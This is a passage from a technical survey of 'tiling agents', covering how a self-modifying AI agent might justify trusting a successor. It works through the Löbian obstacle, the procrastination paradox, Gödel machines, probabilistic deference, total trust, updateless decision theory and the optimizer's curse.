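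The same problem arises even if the second machine never acts. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. If the assistant reports that it has proved an action acceptable, the machine can't act on the report. It has to check every line of the proof itself, though it already knows how the check will turn out. Even without an assistant, the machine can't act on a short proof that an astronomically long proof of acceptability exists. It has to produce the long proof first.

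The obstacle also arises outside set theory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory and computer science rely on, become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that could take the trust step might do something worse than reject good successors. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed at some time and doesn't care when. At each time step, it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next time step.

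The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It trusts whatever its later self proves, so it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases and that it's fine to wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

This fits the suggester-verifier design. Pressing, the fallback, is worth 1. Waiting is worth as much as the agent's next choice. By the trust step, that choice is at least as good as the fallback, so waiting is worth at least 1. The suggester submits this argument as a proof that waiting is no worse than pressing, and the verifier accepts it.

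*Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates the mistake with a mathematician who has proved a theorem by relying on her advisor's proof. The advisor relied on an earlier advisor's proof, and so on without end, so nobody has ever proved the theorem from scratch. This can't happen if each person may rely only on proofs in a weaker theory, because the chain of advisors then has to end.

An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that its later self's conclusions are true, so it can't prove that waiting is acceptable, and it takes its fallback action of pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Any method that gets around the obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

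The paradox is more than a side effect of using an inconsistent theory, which can prove anything. The agent's informal argument doesn't involve formal proofs and needs only enough trust in the later self's reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares also note that a system based on probabilities had the same problem.

Discounting removes the paradox by changing the goal. If a press after *t* steps is worth 0.9ᵗ, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent has no reason to wait. But this agent would rather have a 95 per cent chance of a press now than a certain press at the next step, whereas the original agent would prefer the certain press. A deadline also removes the paradox, because an agent at the last step can't leave the button to anyone else, but it changes the goal too, since the original agent had no deadline. The original agent's difficulty arises because a press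 after a million steps is worth as much as a press now, while waiting forever is worth nothing. The same kind of jump in value left some agents without a best policy.

### A stack of theories

The trust step is possible if the successor's theory is weaker than the agent's. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with added axioms, one for each formula, that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and let each later theory add the same axioms about the one before it. An agent using *T*₇ can then approve a successor that uses *T*₆. All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of infinite number so large that ZFC can't prove it exists. Mathematicians usually make this assumption to show that ZFC is consistent.

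The agent can rewrite itself only seven times, because the seventh successor uses *T*₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Starting from *T*₁₀₀₀ would raise the limit to a thousand. Even numbering the theories with infinite ordinals wouldn't allow endless rewriting, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. Each successor can also prove less than its builder. Fallenstein and Soares treat keeping the same code as a choice like any other, so an agent using *T*₇ can't justify keeping its code by this argument, because its later self would also use *T*₇.

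### An infinite sequence

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that all theorems of the next are true. The theories are consistent but prove some false statements. In one version, they prove that standard set theory is inconsistent.

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a sequence that proves only true statements, at the price of less trust. Each theory consists of Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for whole numbers, and one more axiom:

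$$T_n=\mathrm{PA}+\bigl[\psi(n)\rightarrow\mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\bigr].$$

Here ψ(*n*) is the statement that *n* is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular *n*, PA can prove this by direct calculation, so *T*ₙ proves that *T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA can't prove the general statement that ψ(*n*) holds for every *n*, because that would be a proof that ZFC is consistent. Each agent in the chain can therefore approve the next one but can't prove that the chain will continue forever.

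To show that these theories are consistent, Fallenstein first supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest number *n* then codes a contradiction, and the extra axiom of *T*ₙ has no effect. So *T*ₙ is equivalent to PA, the theory before it is equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on back to *T*₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent. It therefore proves that if *T*₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If *T*₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this, and hence prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem would make ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, *T*₀ is too, and the same follows for each later theory in turn.

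An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust the theory's theorems of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check P for any given number. If such a theorem were false, the theory could verify a counterexample and would contradict itself. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", which means that at every step the world is still there. The rewritten comparison between discounted sums has this form too.

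"The button is pressed at some step" does not have this form, because no finite number of steps without a press refutes it. Fallenstein's result therefore doesn't justify the trust that leads to procrastination, but an agent with that goal also can't use the result to approve a successor. The theories also become weaker along the sequence, though Fallenstein shows that their proof-theoretic ordinal, one standard measure of strength, eventually stops falling.

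Logicians have since found a limit to this kind of trust. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with a similar sequence, and discuss what happens when each theory has to prove more than the consistency of the next. Each theory can prove somewhat more, but there is a limit at a property called 2-consistency. If a theory is 2-consistent, all its theorems of the form "there is an *x* such that every *y* has a certain checkable relation to it" are true, including any such as "there is a step after which the lever never jams". Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. A program could normally list the theories used by an endless line of agents that write one another, so if each agent had to prove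 that its successor's theory was 2-consistent, at least one of the theories would not be 2-consistent.

### One theory with an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other method, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. The method adds a symbol κ to the theory for an unspecified whole number. The new axiom is that if κ is greater than 0 and a statement φ has a proof, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

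Suppose an agent may act only if it can prove that the lever will stay intact for the next κ steps. At step 10, the agent has to prove this up to step 10 + κ. Its successor will act at step 11 only if it has a proof that reaches step 11 + κ. When the first agent relies on that proof, it has to replace κ with κ − 1, so the proof reaches step 11 + (κ − 1), or 10 + κ. This is as far as the first agent needs, and the same calculation works for every later successor.

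The axiom is true whatever number κ stands for, so someone outside the system can choose κ as large as they like and conclude that the lever is safe for that long. The agent can't do this because its theory doesn't even prove that κ is greater than 0, so its guarantee is conditional. It's also unclear what κ would mean to an agent, since nothing in its goal or environment corresponds to κ.

Weaver thinks the "nonstandard flavor" of both constructions is probably unavoidable, and offers another construction. It adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but it doesn't allow the step from "*A* is assertible" to *A*. A separate rule lets the machine act on "*A* is assertible" just as it would act on *A*. This solves the problem of the assistant, because the machine no longer has to check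 the assistant's proofs.

A successor that acts for itself is harder to prove safe. Weaver gives the agents numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each greater by one than the next. Agent *i* has to prove the statement that the goal will be achieved, with "it is assertible that" repeated κᵢ times in front of it. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever like this, although no finite part of the list is contradictory. Weaver also mentions a much simpler solution, which is to forbid the second machine to act and use it only to find proofs. That would rule out most of the successors in the lever examples, which are useful because they press the lever.

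*Vingean Reflection*, a post on the open problems after a MIRI workshop, describes the existing solutions as "by no means satisfactory", although they handle the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Such methods have also been difficult to put into practice. Comments that Open Philanthropy published describe slow progress on a project to build this kind of self-reference into HOL, an existing theorem prover.

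Hibbard doubts that proofs are worth the effort. A proof about the environment has to start from assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. The figure of 0.665, for example, depends on a 10 per cent chance of failure that no proof can establish. But the claim that the new program never departs from its fallback without a valid proof is about source code. Fallenstein and Soares agree that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defend it for claims about source code, where an agent may want very high confidence.

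### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, initial software, possible environments and utility function. It searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to that program now has a higher expected utility than leaving the current software running. It switches when it finds both. The replacement can change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

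Schmidhuber calls every such switch globally optimal. If the machine kept its current software, that software would continue searching and might find something better later. The value of keeping it already includes these later discoveries, so a proof that switching is better also shows that switching is better than waiting for any other replacement the software would find.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the replacement is the best possible program, or that the machine will ever find one. It also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which isn't quite enough. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite sequence shows that consistent theories can prove false statements, and a false theorem about a replacement could trigger a harmful switch. Yudkowsky criticized the criterion for switching as "underspecified" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

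Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. If the proposed replacement is another Gödel machine with the same theory, the Löbian obstacle applies directly. The fallback also causes a problem for other replacements, because to prove that a replacement is better, the machine needs an upper limit on the value of continuing as it is. It can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that its verifier would accept any program, including, by luck, the best one.

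Suppose a Gödel machine presses the lever by hand while it searches, and finds the motor program from the first example, which is worth 7.2. If it waits one step, it gets 0.5 for that step. It can't prove that it won't then install a perfect program, which would press at every step after the installation and be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting could therefore be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, so the machine can't prove that installing the motor program now is better. Schmidhuber's relaxed criterion, which requires only that the replacement be no worse, doesn't help, because 7.2 is still less than 8.6.

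The objection fails if the axioms imply that no program can average more than 0.8 presses per step. Waiting is then worth at most 0.5 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.98, so the machine can prove that it should switch without knowing whether its theory is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove any action strictly better than its fallback. That is too strong in a case like this, but it holds when the machine can't rule out a sufficiently good later discovery.

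Schmidhuber gives an example of a change that is easy to prove beneficial, one that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher with negligible overhead. But finding replacements sooner helps only if they are improvements, and a machine that can't establish that its proofs are reliable can't assume that the replacements it finds will be improvements.

Schmidhuber answered some related questions about ten years before this objection appeared. He argued that later changes won't be destructive because the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful, taking into account all the later changes it leads to. This correctly describes what the machine has to prove, but Fallenstein and Soares dispute whether it can find such a proof. On undecidable cases, Schmidhuber replied that the machine ignores improvements it can't prove useful, and that humans face the same limits. Ignoring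 them keeps the machine safe, but if Fallenstein and Soares are right, it may run its initial software forever. The comparison with humans is also doubtful, since a programmer who is confident that ZFC is consistent, without having a proof in ZFC, would install the faster searcher.

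## Trusting a successor that reasons with probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities could be confident enough in a successor to install it without a proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors.

Proofs have an advantage over probability estimates, which one further fact can overturn. If a successor has proved in a sound theory that an action pays more than $20, then it does, whatever else the builder knows.

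Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate this with a coin. An action pays $50 if the coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, so it pays $30 on average (their paper gives $25). A successor that takes any action it expects to pay more than $20 would take this one. But suppose an adviser sees how the coin landed and proposes the action only after tails. The successor then gets $10 every time it acts. Its estimate of $30 is correct given what it knows, but a builder that knows about the adviser can predict the $10 payoff and should not install this successor.

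If the successor also knew how the adviser worked, it would treat the proposal as evidence of tails, expect $10 and decline. The builder therefore needs to know more than the successor's threshold for acting. It has to consider what the successor's estimates leave out, and whether the successor tends to act on the occasions when they are too high. (This can happen without an adviser, since an agent that picks the option with the highest noisy estimate tends to pick an overestimate, a bias known as the optimizer's curse.)

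### A successor that knows more

The builder is better off if the successor knows everything the builder knows and something more. Suppose the agent can take the action with the coin or keep a safe $20. Without seeing the coin, it takes the action, for an expected $30. If it can see the coin first, it takes the $50 after heads and keeps the $20 after tails, for an expected $35, which is $5 more.

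I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility in a case like this. Let *e* be what the agent might observe and *a* an action it could take afterwards. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\max_a\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]=\max_a\mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

The left-hand side is the value of observing before choosing the best action for each observation, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing one action in advance. An agent that observes first can ignore what it sees and take that same action, so it can't do worse in expectation. It does strictly better if some observation with positive probability would make a different action better. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990) contains another proof.

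Good's theorem explains why an agent with two levers would install a successor that has a sensor, even if the agent doesn't know which lever the successor will press. The theorem applies only if the successor shares the builder's goal, starts with the builder's probabilities, and updates them by conditioning on what it observes. Making the observation must also change nothing else that matters.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". It can fail in Newcomb's problem. An agent that conditions on its action takes only the opaque box, and leaves with $1,000,000 if the predictor is perfect. If it looked inside first, it would take both boxes whatever it saw. A predictor that foresaw this would leave the opaque box empty, so looking would cost the agent $999,000.

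### Deferring to another agent's probabilities

A successor designed to reason better than its builder may not start from the builder's probabilities. The builder then needs some other reason to rely on it. One candidate is the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed for a person's attitude to their own future opinions. In a strong form that also covers other agents, it is

$$\pi(\,\cdot\mid P=\rho)=\rho.$$

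Here π (a policy elsewhere) denotes the builder's probabilities, and *P* denotes the successor's, whatever they turn out to be. If the builder learned that the successor's probabilities were ρ, it would adopt them. Good's argument then applies, with the successor's probabilities in place of the observation. Whatever those probabilities are, the builder would agree with the successor's choice after learning them, so it expects to do at least as well by letting the successor decide.

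A builder shouldn't follow this principle if it expects the successor to lose information. *Reflection and Disagreement* gives the example of Joe, who had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it in a year. Joe can reasonably be more confident about the sushi now than he expects to be then. Similarly, an agent that knows one of two levers is broken shouldn't defer to a successor whose memory of this will be erased.

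The principle also fails for a successor that is unsure of its own probabilities. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such an expert "modest". A successor might be modest because its probabilities come from a long calculation that it can't fully inspect. If the builder learns that the successor's probabilities are ρ, the builder is certain of that fact. But if the successor is modest, ρ gives that fact a probability below 1, so the builder can't adopt ρ without becoming less certain of what it has just learned.

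Defenders of reflection often use a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Briggs points out in *Distorted Reflection* that similar arguments support both reflection and updating by conditioning. Counterexamples to reflection therefore threaten the usual case for conditioning too. Critics reply that the argument for reflection assumes agents are certain of their own probabilities.

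*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2025) traces the disagreement to whether agents without this certainty are known to act reliably on their probabilities. If they are, a coherent agent can violate reflection only briefly, if at all; otherwise, the violations can last and may even be rational. Zollman and Dorst leave open what coherence means for an agent that doesn't reliably act on its probabilities. Someone building a complicated successor may face this question, because a program's stated probability that a lever is loose need not match its choices about the lever.

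### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert make any decision on one's behalf. The builder is sure of its own probabilities and judges the results by its own utility function.

Suppose the builder thinks a lever is equally likely to be loose or stiff. The successor will give "loose" a probability of 90 per cent if the lever is loose and 20 per cent if it is stiff. (These probabilities are from Dorst and colleagues.) The successor is modest, because even when the lever is loose, it gives a 10 per cent chance to the lever being stiff, in which case its own probability for "loose" would be 20 per cent. The builder can't satisfy the reflection principle here, because if it learned that the successor's probability was 90 per cent, it would be certain that the lever was loose rather than 90 per cent confident.

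The builder should still let the successor decide. Suppose using a motor setting has positive value if the lever is loose and negative value if the lever is stiff, and not using the setting has value 0.

| Gain if loose, loss if stiff | Builder decides | Successor decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the successor uses the setting only when the lever is loose. In the second, the possible gain is so large that both agents use it whether the lever is loose or stiff, and in the third, the possible loss makes both refuse. The successor never does worse than the builder in expectation. It uses the setting with a stiff lever only if the gain is more than four times the loss, and in that case the builder would have used it too.

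Another successor might give "loose" a probability of 20 per cent when the lever is loose and 80 per cent when it is stiff. With equal gain and loss, it uses the setting only when it shouldn't, for an expected utility of −0.5. Its two probabilities average 50 per cent, the same as the builder's own. Briggs describes reflection roughly as matching one's current probability to the probability one expects to have later. This successor passes that test, while the useful successor fails it with an average of 55 per cent. So the builder can't decide which successor to trust by comparing their average probabilities with its own.

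Dorst and colleagues find a condition that gives the right answer in both cases, which they call total trust. For every quantity *X* and every number *t*, the builder's estimate of *X*, given that the successor's estimate is at least *t*, must itself be at least *t*:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[X\mid \mathbb{E}_P(X)\ge t\bigr]\ge t.$$

They prove that total trust holds exactly when the builder expects the successor's choice to be at least as good as its own in every decision problem. The coin example illustrates one half of the proof. Once the adviser has made a proposal, the builder expects the action to pay $10, while the successor expects $30, so total trust fails at *t* = 30. If the two options are the action and a safe $20, the successor takes the action, but the builder would rather have the $20. Any other failure of total trust leads to a similar choice between an uncertain quantity and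 a fixed amount.

The other half is harder because the condition has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample to a weaker version that covers only probabilities of propositions. In the lever example, suppose the builder gives 17 per cent to loose, 56 per cent to stiff and 27 per cent to jammed. A setting gains 29 if the lever is loose and loses 3 if it is stiff or 13 if it is jammed. The successor's probabilities differ from state to state, but in all three it would use the setting. The builder therefore expects to lose 0.26 by letting the successor decide, even though the builder satisfies the weaker condition and so can trust the successor's probabilities about every proposition.

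A builder may not need to trust its successor about everything. Dorst and colleagues compare this to trusting a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. If the successor's job is to press a lever, the builder may only need to trust it about the lever.

Total trust also doesn't establish that the successor is the best one available. *Local Trust* discusses a forecaster, Alice, who is better in every way than the person consulting her. When Alice forecasts 75 per cent, that person's best estimate after hearing her forecast is 70 per cent. They would rather use Alice's figure than their earlier estimate, but the corrected figure is better still. A builder in the same position could install the correction along with the successor.

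In this framework, the payoff of an option depends on the state of the world and not on who chose it, which rules out a predictor that rewards one decision procedure and punishes another. The builder also needs probabilities for what the successor will believe in each state, and it may lack the computing power to calculate them.

### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

An ordinary Bayesian agent is certain of every mathematical truth, including what any program that halts will output. A real agent may be unsure what its successor will output because it hasn't run the successor's program. Demski and colleagues call this computational uncertainty. Their starting point for dealing with it is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016.

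Ordinary Dutch-book arguments set too strict a standard here, because someone who has finished a long calculation can always win money from someone who has not. Logical induction therefore requires only that an agent's probabilities not be easy to exploit. These probabilities act as prices in a market where simple, efficient programs trade shares in statements such as "the successor will press the lever". No such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The probabilities improve as the agent computes more, but the early ones can be almost anything.

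*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a 2018 post, uses this approach to argue that an expected-utility maximizer would choose another maximizer as its successor. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the program that will choose next. A maximizer successor could take the same action as any rival program and hand over to the same program the rival would have chosen, so it will do this or something it rates at least as highly. If the present agent trusts that later rating, it can't rate the rival strictly above every choice that leaves a maximizer in charge.

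The argument needs four assumptions:

- The value of "whatever I do" must equal the value of the particular action the agent will take. A causal agent violates this when it plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor.
- The environment must be fair, so that an action is worth as much when a maximizer takes it as when the rival does.
- The maximizer must be able to work out the rival's action in time to copy it.
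- The present agent must trust the later agent's estimates, even after supposing that the later agent will take a particular action.

To show why copying is needed, the post describes an environment that rewards an agent for performing the hamster dance. Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that it remembers the steps, and another program is certain to get them right. The agent then has a reason to hand over to that program, even though the environment doesn't penalize maximizers. If the agent could compute the program's next move, it could make the move itself and remain a maximizer. But an agent that has a second to choose can't copy a move that takes an hour to compute. The argument therefore doesn't cover one of the main reasons to install a successor, which is that it can think for longer.

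The fourth assumption is the least secure. The post defends it only for facts the later agent is guaranteed to know, such as which action it has just computed. A commenter objected that a logical inductor may never become certain of a true statement if no proof settles it. The author replied that the argument needs only facts settled by the time of the later choice, but became less confident that the assumption holds for every condition. The assumption probably also fails if the later agent discards information.

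Random exploration breaks the argument even if all four assumptions hold. If the successor takes a worthless random action one time in a hundred, its choice can be worse than the rival's. The present agent would do better with a successor that doesn't explore. Without exploration, however, some actions have zero probability, and the agent can't condition on them. If their probabilities are tiny but not zero, the agent can make the mistake from the cosmic-ray case, where it avoids the $100 because it associates taking the money with a malfunction. The post doesn't resolve this conflict. Its proof also relies on exact equalities that logical inductors reach only in the limit, so small errors might build up along a chain of successors.

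### When rewriting gains nothing

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an updateless agent, which evaluates its responses from its prior, has no reason to rewrite itself. They describe a rewrite by the responses it forces the agent to make. For each self-modifying action *a*, there is an ordinary action *â* that looks the same from outside. For example, if *a* is a robot resoldering its own circuits, *â* is the robot pretending to resolder them.

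Suppose a policy takes the self-modifying action *a* after observation *o*. Demski and colleagues remove it with

$$\mathrm{elim}(\pi,o,a)(o')=\begin{cases}\hat a & \text{if } o'=o,\\ a' & \text{if } a \text{ forces the response } a' \text{ to } o',\\ \pi(o') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Repeating this until no self-modification is left gives the effective policy, eff(π). For example, a robot normally presses a stiff lever, but when it sees a warning light, it resolders itself to wait instead. A second robot that follows the effective policy only pretends to solder when it sees the light, and waits when the lever is stiff. It behaves like the first robot, but it was always going to wait.

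The model assumes that this process ends in a single answer, which excludes endless loops of rewriting. It also assumes that every rewrite works, so the failure branch of the one-step equation disappears. The agent therefore never has reason to keep its present code just because a rewrite might fail.

The first fairness assumption is that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. The game in which a thermometer destroys the prizes of agents that run hot violates this assumption. Demski and colleagues think some such assumption is unavoidable, because otherwise an environment could punish agents just for keeping their design.

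The first theorem is that fairness is enough to ensure that UDT 1.1, the version that chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. Any such policy has the same value as its effective policy, which the agent could have chosen directly.

This is a weak kind of trust because the agent has already settled every later response, so it doesn't have to rely on a successor's unpredictable choices. Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying" because it doesn't address the Vingean principle. They also consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent that makes all its decisions in one calculation.

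UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, and its uncertainty about its other responses can give it a reason to rewrite itself. In the button game, two green presses pay $10 and two red presses pay $5. An agent that thinks its other press has a 20 per cent chance of being green would press red, for an expected $4. If it can instead press green and rewrite itself so that the other press will also be green, it gets $10, so it rewrites itself even though the game is fair.

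The second theorem excludes such cases with a coordination assumption. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good as the actual response when the agent considers that response alone. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the best policy, but a single green press looks worse than a red one.

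Suppose that a UDT 1.0 agent strictly prefers to rewrite itself after some observation. By fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual policy. By coordination, the effective policy's response to that observation must look at least as good to the agent as rewriting. But that response isn't a rewrite, so the agent can't strictly prefer rewriting. Demski and colleagues admit that the result explains little about trust, since it follows from the "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

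### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

The third theorem makes the agent reason about its decision procedure. It allows only rewrites that force a single response to a different observation, and that response can't be another rewrite. Let *m* be a rewrite that forces response *r* later, and let *m̂* be the matching pretence. The proof compares the rewrite with ordinary actions *a* that the agent could take now and responses *a*′ that it could make later:

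$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[u\mid m]&=\mathbb{E}[u\mid \hat m,\ r]\\
&\le\max_{a,a'}\mathbb{E}[u\mid a,\ a']\\
&\le\max_a\mathbb{E}[u\mid a,\ \text{I later make the response from the best pair}]\\
&=\max_a\mathbb{E}[u\mid a,\ \text{I later make the response my rule selects}]\\
&=\max_a\mathbb{E}[u\mid a].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses a more detailed fairness assumption, that rewriting is worth the same as pretending to rewrite when the agent would have made response *r* anyway. The second line holds because the best pair of actions is at least as good as any particular pair. The third is an assumption called faith in joint argmax. The fourth assumes coordination, meaning that the response from the best pair is also the one that looks best by itself. The last line requires the agent to be certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule. Together, these lines imply that the rewrite is worth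 no more than the best ordinary action.

Unlike the first two theorems, this theorem gives the agent a reason to trust a choice it has not yet made. The agent knows how it will choose later, but not what it will choose. But the third line also requires the agent to value that choice as though it had already compared all the options. Suppose there are 1,000 possible later responses, and the agent has time to examine only a few. It finds that response 412 would be worth 0.9, but it values "the best response, whatever it is" at only 0.7. A rewrite that forces response 412 then looks better by 0.2 than leaving the choice open. The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to value its unknown choice at 0.9 or more.

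Demski and colleagues make the same criticism. In their comparison, the agent must know how good its next chess move will be before it knows the move, which they call "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". They also note that the proof nests one expectation inside another, so the agent must assign probabilities to its own probabilities. A known framework makes this consistent, but no real computer could use it.

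They hope that logical induction will help with both problems, but it is hard to combine with updateless reasoning. An updateless agent consults its prior, and a logical inductor's early beliefs are nearly arbitrary, so the agent should use what it has since calculated unless it has a good reason not to, as with evidence in counterfactual mugging. It is also unclear what counts as an observation for an agent that changes its mind by thinking. Demski and colleagues treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation, but a statement describing that list is much longer than any the inductor has assigned a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its probabilities to such statements.

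Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further consistency conditions would then allow a version of the third theorem. In *coherent care*, Demski was still looking for an achievable next theorem, and considered the need to supply a prior a real drawback of updateless decision theory. One open question is which mathematical truths that prior should include.

### Learning what later choices are worth

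*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace the strongest of these assumptions with learning. The paper is unsigned and undated, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025. Its author is probably Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), because it appears on the personal website of a mathematics PhD student who gives only the name Ed and lists a paper on cyclic ablation.

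The first result follows from the chain above. If the agent undervalues its unknown choice by at most ε, the third line holds with ε added to its right-hand side. The later steps don't increase this error, so a rewrite can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. With 1,000 responses and an error of 0.2, the agent could give up at most 0.2 to force response 412.

The error then has to shrink. The paper uses a type of agent that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer introduced in 2023. The agent faces decisions repeatedly and tests hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a minimum reward it should yield. It stops relying on hypotheses whose options yield less than that minimum. If the best pair of actions is worth 0.9, a hypothesis that recommends it with a minimum slightly below 0.9 will keep passing its tests. The paper concludes that the agent's average shortfall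 from the best pair tends to zero and that, under further conditions, the average advantage it sees in rewriting itself does too.

The average error can tend to zero even if the agent keeps making errors. Suppose the agent overvalues a rewrite by 0.2 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By round 1,024 it has made this mistake 11 times, yet the average error is about 0.002. A small average error is good enough for choices that the agent can reverse in the next round. But one bad round is enough for the agent to make a permanent rewrite, so the result doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its design.

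The agent can learn about a rewrite without carrying it out. By the fairness assumption, a rewrite is worth the same as pretending to rewrite and then giving the response the rewrite would have forced. The agent can try this, see what happens and go back to its old behavior.

Another problem arises when an agent treats its present choice as evidence about its later ones. In an example from the paper, one action is worth 0.9 if the agent later makes the better response and 0.2 if it makes the worse one. A second action is worth 0.8 or 0.1 in the same cases, so the first is better whichever response follows. But if the agent takes the first action as evidence that it will make the worse response, and the second as evidence that it will make the better one, it values them at 0.2 and 0.8 and chooses the second. The main version of the result avoids this by assuming that the agent's choices in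 different situations carry no information about one another.

The paper offers two ways to drop that assumption. One uses a weaker condition that the agent can check for itself, but the agent may then settle for less than the best policy. The other has the agent commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, in an ever smaller share of rounds. Exploration broke the exact argument of the 2018 post, but here it adds almost nothing to the average loss. Exploration still works only if the situation repeats and mistakes aren't fatal, so it would not help the agent that might sink while swimming to another island.

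The proof for the exploring agent also appears to have a gap. It relies on accurate estimates in the rounds when the agent tries a given pair, then assumes the average error over all rounds must vanish too. For pairs the agent tries only when exploring, those rounds are a vanishing share of the total, so the conclusion also needs a guarantee that the agent remembers what it learned and uses it in the other rounds.

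All these results concern rewrites that change one response and leave the agent's system of probabilities in place. A successor with its own logical inductor would have its own estimates, and *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open how one agent should evaluate the other's estimates. An agent that wants to build a better reasoner therefore still needs grounds for something like total trust in it, and must find them without working through every state and every belief the successor might have.

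## Choosing among candidate successors from noisy estimates

An agent that can't prove a successor safe may still be able to estimate the successor's value, by testing it or by calculating for as long as time allows. The agent will often have several candidates, and its estimate for each will contain some error. If it installs the candidate with the highest estimate, it will tend to install one it has overrated.

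### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than it expected. The shortfall grows with the number of options, because extreme errors become more likely. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a figure of about 2 for 30 options.

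The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for different distances between the true values, with the same errors as before:

| Distance between true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
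| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

(The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 in the second row, because of an error in the simulation.)

An agent that has run its present program for a long time knows fairly well what that program is worth. It knows less about the candidates, so its estimates of them have larger errors. The optimizer's curse therefore biases the agent towards replacing itself.

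### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, the agent's probabilities for the true values before it made the estimates. In the simplest case, the true values have a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *s*², and the errors are normal with variance *e*². After an estimate *V*, the expected true value is

$$\hat v=m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(V-m).$$

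This moves the estimate towards the mean, and moves it further when the errors are large.

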